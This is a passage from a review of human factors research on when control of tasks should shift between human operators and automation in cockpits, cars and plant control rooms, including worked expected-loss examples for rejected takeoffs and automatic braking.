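A prompt that leaves the final key press to the operator lets her update her understanding of who has the task as she acts. Designers must then decide what the system does if she doesn't respond. In Montgomery's study, the label turned red and the gauges stayed where they were, which is harmless in a laboratory. In Gomaa and colleagues' second study, the car braked to a stop.

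When the computer returns a task to the operator, the announcement would also need to give her some of the context she has lost. "Fuel is yours: pump 3 has failed and tank A is falling" takes about three seconds to say and saves her some searching. But it also takes more attention than a tone, which is a reason to keep the message short when the system takes a task away because she is overloaded. A fuller message would suit the return of the task, though none of these experiments varied the content of the message in this way.

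A display could also show how close the system is to a shift, for example with a bar that rises towards the limit as the operator's estimated workload increases. She could then see a shift coming even without knowing the rule behind it, which would partly answer Billings and Woods's objection. But the bar would give her another gauge to monitor, and she would need to watch it most closely when she had the least attention to spare.

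## Whether the system or the operator should make the shift

A prompt that waits for the operator's key press is one way to divide authority over a shift. Designers can also give her more say than that, or less. Clamann uses the term "invocation authority" for the power to decide when a task changes hands. For a pilot who might hand her steering to the computer, the main arrangements are:

- The operator decides. The computer takes the steering only when she presses a key.
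- The system suggests. A message offers help, and she keeps the steering unless she accepts.
- The system acts unless she objects. A message announces the takeover, and the computer goes ahead after a few seconds unless she refuses.
- The system acts. The computer takes the steering and tells her afterwards, if at all.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the last three correspond to level 5, level 6, and level 7 or higher. The levels here apply to the decision to shift, not to how much of the steering the computer then does. A pilot who presses a key to start a fully automatic approach still has complete authority over the shift.

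A system that suggests a takeover and one that takes over unless the pilot vetoes it differ only in what happens when she doesn't answer. If she is too busy to read the message, the first system leaves her steering, probably when she most needs help, while the second takes over the steering, possibly without her noticing.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), described the choice as a tradeoff between workload and unpredictability. An operator who makes every shift herself knows why it happened, but deciding takes attention. If the system makes the shifts, she is spared those decisions but has to cope with changes she didn't expect.

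### A brain signal or a key press

Bailey and colleagues tested both ends of the range in two experiments, published in 2006. In each, 40 students worked on a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for three 15-minute trials, and the researchers analysed data from 36 of the students. The computer monitored four gauges and missed 10% of the faults for half of the students and 35% for the rest. The students had to catch the missed faults while they managed the fuel and tracked a target. Only the tracking task shifted between the student and the computer.

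In the first experiment, half the students triggered the shifts through the engagement index, calculated from their own EEG. In the second, half pressed the spacebar whenever they wanted the computer to take over tracking for ten seconds. In both experiments, each of the other students was yoked to one of the students who triggered the shifts.

| | Own EEG | Yoked partners | Own key press | Yoked partners |
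|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Missed faults caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Gauge values recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload rating | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

None of the differences in the first experiment was significant. Yoking isolated the effect of basing the shifts on the student's own brain activity, and doing so did not measurably improve these averages.

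The researchers also gave every student a 20-item questionnaire on attitudes to automated devices and split the group at the median score. Students prone to complacency recalled 54.5% of the gauge values and the others 73.3%. The gap came mainly from the yoked students, whose shifts were borrowed from other students. Bailey and colleagues concluded that a brain-based system may protect the awareness of complacent people. But the follow-up tests they report compared the complacent yoked students with the less complacent students in both the yoked and own-shift groups. To support their conclusion, they would need a significant difference between complacent students with their own shifts and complacent yoked students, and they report none. Each of the four subgroups had only about nine students.

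Gauge recall is also a narrow test of awareness, because it covers only perception, the first of Endsley's levels. At the end of each trial, the screen went blank and the students reported the current values of five extra displays, such as oil pressure and heading. A student could remember the oil pressure correctly without knowing whether it was too low or how it would change. The displays also followed a script, so there was little to understand or foresee. Recall rose from 50% in the first trial to 77% in the third, probably in part because the students had learned what they would be asked.

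In the second experiment, the students with the key made 43% more fuel error than their yoked partners and rated their workload 21% higher, both significant differences. Yoking is less able to isolate a single cause here, because the two groups differed in three ways. The students with the key got help at moments they had chosen, knew about each shift in advance, and had to decide when to press. The burden of deciding apparently outweighed the benefits of the other two.

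Bailey and colleagues found further support for this in the number of key presses. Students who called on the automation more often tracked worse and reported more workload. But struggling students have more reason to press the key, so poor tracking may have caused the presses rather than the reverse. The analysis also seems to have counted each of the 18 students three times, once per trial, although they rated their workload only once.

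Workload was the only measure that differed significantly between the students who used their EEG and those who used the key. It was 20% lower with the EEG system. The key group's extra load seems to come from being in charge of the shifts rather than from having less help. Most of them left the tracking automated only about 7% of the time, but their yoked partners had exactly as little help and rated their workload at 60.5, close to both groups in the first experiment.

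The design probably exaggerated that load. Each press turned on the automation for only ten seconds, which the researchers chose to match the average automated spell in the first experiment. A student who wanted a minute of automation had to press six times and judge each time whether it was worth the trouble. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that longer spells, or spells whose length the operator sets, might suit people better.

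### Letting the operator choose

An operator can keep her authority without attending to every shift if she gives instructions at a higher level. Miller and Parasuraman proposed a delegation interface that lets the operator give instructions much as a coach calls a play. She names a plan that she and the automation share, such as searching an area with two aircraft, and the automation fills in the steps. She can specify the route or leave it to the automation. One decision then covers many shifts, and she knows roughly what the automation will do.

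Operator control has done better in experiments where each choice lasted longer than the ten seconds in Bailey and colleagues' study. In the early 2010s, researchers compared three ways of changing the level of automation in AutoCAMS, a simulation of a highly automated process-control plant. Thirty-six people trained for three hours and then worked for four hours, partly in loud noise. Events triggered the changes for one group, the participants' own performance triggered them for another, and the third group made the changes themselves.

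No group clearly performed best. The people who made their own changes managed the plant more actively and felt more confident than those in the two adaptive groups. The performance trigger produced the highest workload, fatigue and anxiety. The researchers called the advantage of operator control marginal and added that such a system may be easier to design.

This reverses Bailey and colleagues' finding on workload, but the two studies also used different automatic triggers. The EEG loop did not judge the students' performance. A performance trigger shifts a task because the operator has done badly, so she may take each shift as a reprimand. A process plant also changes more slowly than a wandering target, so choosing a level of automation takes less of the operator's attention.

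In *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2012), Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues found that people who set the level of automation themselves reported more workload than people whose performance determined it. Those who set it themselves also detected more changes and were more confident in their decisions. Higher confidence is a doubtful benefit by itself, because an operator can be confident and wrong. The better change detection is stronger evidence for operator control, since it suggests that deciding about the automation had not drawn people away from watching the situation. Gloria Calhoun, an Air Force researcher, argued for operator control in a 2022 review titled *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*.

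In the 2003 experiment described earlier, with 40 people and a gauge trigger, Clamann compared suggested with mandated shifts. In one trial the computer proposed the shift and the participant accepted or declined, and in the other the computer imposed it. Clamann expected suggestions to do harm when the automation analysed information or supported decisions, because answering them would add to an already demanding job, but found no sign of this. During automated periods, people did better on the main task with suggested shifts, whatever kind of automation they had.

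The comparison covers only the minutes when the automation was on. People who can decline help will presumably accept it when it is useful to them, so the automated minutes in the two trials were not directly comparable. Some of the advantage may come from this selection rather than from the help working better. There were probably about eight people in each of the five groups (four with different kinds of automation and one with none), too few to rule out that suggestions suit some kinds of help better than others.

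Another experiment separated operators' freedom to choose from the kind of prompt they received. Sixty people worked with AutoCAMS under the same alternation of noise and quiet. Some could change the level of automation whenever they liked, some received prompts, and some had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harm from noise, partly because people chose higher levels of automation when it was noisy. Having to choose had a marginal advantage. Operators can evidently recognise that they need more help and ask for it, at least under a steady stress that leaves them time to think.

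Setting the automation level of each task separately can hurt performance. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe US Air Force experiments in which people assigned imaging jobs to several uncrewed aircraft and then re-routed the aircraft. People finished both tasks faster when the tasks had similar levels of automation than when only one was highly automated. Mixed levels also hurt performance in a follow-up with a heavier workload, and Ruff and Calhoun attributed this to mode errors. The experimenters fixed the levels, so neither the operators nor the system made any shifts, but either kind of shift can produce mixed levels. A play that sets the levels of related tasks together would avoid some of these mixtures.

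The Navy researchers in Morrison's collection suggested that the system should take over the harder and less rewarding tasks, because pilots tend to attend to the easier or more rewarding ones. A pilot would probably agree to that shift, so the system could make it without asking. But this guideline relies on a prediction about what pilots want, and it fails for a pilot who is enjoying a difficult task or needs the practice.

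### Decisions too fast for consent

Leaving the shift to the operator has a weakness in an emergency. William Rouse argued in 1988 that someone with enough spare capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little help. An operator who needs the aid therefore has too little attention left to ask for it.

Two older experiments that Inagaki reviews support Rouse. Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993) found that tired people were less likely to turn the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it. Harris, Goernert and colleagues (1994) found that shifts made by the operator may help less than shifts made by the computer when workload changes suddenly. Other results in the same review favor involving the operator. Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) found that people managed resources more efficiently when they could decide whether to automate tracking, and Hilburn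 and colleagues (1993) found a slight disadvantage when the computer acted without the operator's approval.

Inagaki bases his own argument on a pilot's decision whether to abandon a takeoff when an engine fails, not on who performs better on average. Every takeoff has a decision speed, V1. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise to continue and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and throttle back the engines. She may hesitate because the alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

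Inagaki compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer decides. Expected loss is the harm from each bad outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. In an example with invented numbers, four alerts in five are genuine, and the computer stops the aircraft at every alert. The pilot correctly ignores nine false alerts in ten but hesitates for two seconds on one genuine alert in ten.

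Far below V1, the decision speed for rejecting a takeoff, there is plenty of runway left, so the pilot's hesitation does no harm and a needless stop causes only a small loss, say 1 unit. If 20% of alerts are false and the computer stops for every alert, its expected loss from needless stops is 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. If the pilot stops for only a tenth of the false alerts, her expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.02. The pilot should decide at these speeds because she filters out most false alerts.

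Just below V1, a two-second delay leaves too little runway to stop. Suppose that an overrun counts as a loss of 100 units and a needless stop at this speed as a loss of 5. If the computer decides, the expected loss per alert is 0.2 × 5, or 1. If the pilot decides, it is 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 from hesitating on genuine alerts plus 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 from stopping on false ones, or 8.1, so the computer should decide. With these losses, the pilot would do better only if she hesitated on fewer than about one genuine alert in 90.

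Inagaki reached the same conclusion in general form. The pilot should have authority well below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the situation, so neither the pilot nor the computer should have permanent authority.

An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before the takeoff decision speed, V1, and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes make mistakes in working out which applies. Inagaki showed that the pilot could keep authority over the decision at all times only if the display told her directly to go or to abort. But Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found in experiments that a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority between person and computer did.

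Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) extended the comparison to an emergency procedure at a nuclear power station. They simulated three arrangements, in which the automation waited for the operator's approval, went ahead unless the operator vetoed it, or acted and then informed the operator. The veto arrangement had the shortest expected completion time, and acting first gave the lowest workload. The operators were also simulated, so the results depend on assumptions about how fast and reliable people are.

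### Warning the driver or braking for her

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, applied the same reasoning to cars. If a vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing, the computer can warn her or apply the brakes itself. With a warning, the probability of avoiding the accident is the product of three probabilities: that the computer recognises the danger, that it recognises that she isn't braking, and that she responds in time. Automatic braking removes the third factor, so it prevents at least as many accidents as warnings do, however unreliable the computer is, and more if drivers ever ignore warnings or respond too late.

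If a car's computer recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of cases in which the driver isn't braking, automatic braking prevents 94% of accidents caused by a failure to brake. A warning prevents 75% of them if the driver responds to 80% of warnings.

Automatic warning and automatic braking also produce false alarms at the same rate, which equals the probability that the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one times the probability that it correctly sees that the driver isn't braking. A false warning is a nuisance, but needless hard braking may cause the car behind to run into her.

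Inagaki and Sheridan treat safe and dangerous situations separately, so their formulas leave out how common each one is. Suppose that in 100,000 checks there are ten real emergencies in which the driver fails to brake, and that the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one once in 1,000 times. A warning prevents about 7.5 accidents and automatic braking about 9.4, with about 99 false alarms in either case. Automatic braking thus prevents about two more accidents but replaces 99 needless warnings with needless brakings. That is worthwhile only if the extra harm of a needless braking over a needless warning is, on average, less than about a fiftieth of the harm of an accident. If the computer made ten times as many false alarms, the limit would fall to about one five-hundredth.

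The case for machine authority depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. False alarms also weaken the case for warning the driver instead. In this example about nine warnings in ten are wrong, and a driver who has learned that will not respond to 80% of them. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react, while automatic braking doesn't have to allow for her reaction time.

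Preventing an action is harder to justify than supplying a missing one. Inagaki and Sheridan's second case is a driver about to change lanes in front of a faster car. The computer has to infer her intention early, for instance from how often she glances at the mirror, so it will make more mistakes than when it reads a brake pedal. It can give a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so she has to push harder (soft protection), or ignore her steering for a while (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents but is the worst when the computer is wrong, because it stops the driver from making a safe lane change.

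In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007, 2008), drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) had earlier treated acceptance as a separate question, because people may not accept automation that has authority under time pressure even when safety requires it.

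### Testing the two cases against each other

Defenders of operator control can answer the argument from urgency by having the operator decide in advance. The commander of an AEGIS ship does this by setting the rules before an attack, and a driver could do it by agreeing to emergency braking when she starts the car. Like any event rule, this consent covers only dangers that somebody foresaw.

The argument from urgency justifies machine authority only where a delay of a second or two is harmful and the machine seldom raises a false alarm. Most of the triggers in experiments on adaptive automation respond to workload or engagement, which change over tens of seconds and are hard to measure. An operator would often have time to accept or refuse a takeover based on such a trigger.

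Giving the system authority over these slower shifts has to be justified differently, by showing that it chooses better moments than the operator or a clock would. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested the comparison with a clock because the benefits in earlier work might have come simply from occasional changes in the level of automation. The level changed with task performance for one group and with the passage of time for another. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, although the first had significantly more changes. That imbalance makes the result harder to interpret, and Ruff and colleagues recommended a yoked follow-up. In both this study and Bailey and colleagues' first experiment, shifts timed by measurement were no better than shifts timed without it, but in the yoked experiment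 by Prinzel and colleagues they were much better.

Supporters of machine authority can answer the worry about unpredictability by letting the operator override the system. In his 2025 review, Johnson concludes that trust develops better when states or events trigger the shifts and the user can see what is happening and quickly reverse a shift. He warns that opaque or badly timed performance triggers can erode trust. The evidence for this probably includes the AutoCAMS result on anxiety, so the two should not count as separate findings. Because his review pools adaptable with adaptive systems, its estimates of benefit cannot settle which is better.

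An override protects the operator only if she knows what she is overriding. In 1994, a pilot landing an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in Japan accidentally selected the mode for abandoning the landing. He knew the mode was on but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it, and he pushed to descend. According to Inagaki, the computer treated his push as a disturbance and responded by commanding a stronger climb. He then pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed. Under the soft protection that Inagaki and Sheridan favour, by contrast, the machine yields if the driver persists.

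In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose the level of transparency was no better than a fixed setting. Choosing how much the system explains is different from choosing who does a task, so the result doesn't transfer directly to shifts. It does count against the assumption that giving people a choice improves performance because they know what they need.

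Responsibility complicates the matter for both sides. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan say that if this means the human must always be in control, it forbids a machine to brake on its own. They also point out that it is unfair to blame an operator for an accident that she had the authority but not the time to prevent. But a machine that may act without her consent can also fail, so she may feel obliged to watch it constantly.

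In both time-critical examples, the machine takes over a task. No comparable emergency requires it to hand one back without asking. Any improvement in monitoring comes later, so there is usually time to offer the task and let the operator finish what she is doing. The reason to impose a return is that an operator who has drifted out of the loop may not realise it and may decline the offer. Students in Bailey and colleagues' second experiment kept the tracking to themselves more than 90% of the time, which suggests the opposite tendency, but their trials were busy and lasted only 15 minutes, and operators may behave differently in the sixth hour of a quiet flight. None of the experiments here compared offered and imposed returns to see which leaves people better at monitoring afterwards.
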